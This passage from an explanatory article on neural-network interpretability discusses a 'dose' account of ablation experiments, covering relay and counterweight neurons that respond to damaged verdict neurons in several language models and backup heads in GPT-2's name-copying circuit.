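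Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the reference data contain both classes equally, but it can be far from neutral for a particular pair. For example, if a pair has activations of 5 and 4.5, setting the unit to 4 gives a dose of −3. In the true-or-false data, mean ablation gave doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. The dose in resample ablation depends on which prompt supplies the value. A prompt with the same answer gives a dose near 1 and changes little, while one with the opposite answer gives a dose near −1. Some of the noise in earlier studies could therefore come from researchers unknowingly giving different doses.

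Ahmad and colleagues propose that the contribution of a later unit follows a straight line:

contribution = constant + slope × dose

The constant reflects what the unit contributes through other routes, and the slope shows how it responds to the damaged component. A unit with a positive slope is a "relay", which passes the signal on, and a unit with a negative slope is a "counterweight", which works against it. One counterweight neuron in Mistral-7B has a constant of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. It lowers the margin for the right answer by about 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 at a dose of 0, and has almost no effect at a dose of −1. Someone who saw only the intact and swapped models would conclude that the neuron had compensated for the damage, but on this account it followed the same rule at every dose.

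### The verdict neurons and their counterweights

The researchers first looked for neurons that reliably supported the right verdict on both true and false statements. They found one such "core" neuron in Llama-3-8B and two each in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Swapping these neurons to a dose of −1 reduced the models' margins by 53% to 57%.

Ahmad and colleagues describe this as the core's share of the verdict, which probably overstates it. A swap adds evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. If the core alone decided the verdict, swapping it would reverse the margin completely, a fall of 200%. If the margin falls roughly linearly, neutralising the core would reduce it by only 26% to 28%. That is a large effect for one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands, but the average margin still favoured the right answer after a full swap, so most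 of the verdict must have other support.

Counterweights provide some of that support, in amounts that vary between models. In Gemma, one neuron restored 17% of the margin that the swap had erased on true statements and 25% on false ones. The corresponding neuron in Llama made very little difference. In Qwen, the corresponding neuron still pushed the output away from the right answer after a full swap.

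The researchers tested 81 later directions in total, mostly single neurons, and report that 68 followed the law: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Directions that responded more strongly tended to have input weights more closely aligned with the core's output, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Researchers might be able to use this alignment to guess which parts will compensate before they remove anything, but not to distinguish counterweights from relays.

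The evidence for an exact straight line is weaker than "68 of 81" suggests, because a direction passed if its slope was reliably different from zero, even if a line fitted it poorly. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance. But a simple curve had about a sixth of the squared error, adjusted for the uncertainty in each measurement. Beyond a full swap, most responses levelled off. The results support a gradual response within the normal range of activations, and a straight line is a useful approximation of it.

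They also cover one main task, with the verdict read from a single token. The researchers chose the 81 directions because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, rather than sampling at random, so the proportion of counterweights could be quite different among other directions.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are not directly comparable because, unlike deleting a value, swapping it need not shrink the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues also measured a margin between answers, which rescaling affects less than it affects a single score.

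### Can the dose account explain backup heads?

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2's name-copying circuit, which other researchers had mapped. They varied the dose on two of the three name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. One of the suppression heads that McDougall and colleagues had studied had the largest slope, about seven times the next largest. Five of the seven backup heads tested also had reliable negative slopes, but these were much smaller. The other two backup heads barely responded.

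This is good evidence that some apparent backup behaviour is a response already present in the intact model, though it doesn't show that all of it is. The third name mover could still respond, so the test doesn't show how the backups behave when all three are removed, which is when Gong and colleagues saw the backups' contribution triple. They also found that the backups' response grew as they removed more name movers. This fits a gradual response better than a sudden switch, but three steps are too few to establish that the growth is linear.

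Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out the possibility that a component with almost no role in the intact model becomes active only after an ablation. Testing the backups at many doses, with all three name movers held at the same dose, would help settle this. Their explanation also remains untested on the varied text where Rushing and Nanda found repair very noisy.

### Concentrated and buffered at once

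Even if the explanation turns out to be incomplete, the verdict neurons show that a few neurons can account for a large share of a prediction while others reduce the effect of losing them. A concentrated network may therefore survive losing its most important part, so a flat ablation curve doesn't prove that a network is distributed.

A correct description of the core may therefore not be enough to interpret the network. It could explain the intact network's prediction well and still overestimate the damage from removing the core, because it leaves out the parts that compensate. The completeness test is designed to detect such omissions.

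A measurement of fragility depends as much on the replacement value as on the component being replaced. Replacing readout A's top feature with its mean caused no mistakes, but setting it to zero made the readout miss every dog. The dose account explains the difference, because the mean was a dose of 0 for every image, while zero was a full swap for dogs and no change for other animals.

Li and Janson's optimal ablation would avoid the worst of this by choosing the least damaging constant. But it uses the same constant for every prompt, and the midpoint differs from pair to pair, so it can't guarantee a neutral dose. Choosing the dose directly requires a matched prompt with the opposite answer. Such prompts are easy to write for true-or-false statements but much harder for open-ended text.

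Researchers can separate the two questions by ablating a component twice, once with everything after it frozen at its original activations and once with everything free to respond. In the opening example, the first test gives a drop of 5, which is the better guide to where the information was. The second gives a drop of 2, which is the better guide to how well the network would cope without that information. Freezing is risky because it combines activations that would never normally occur together.
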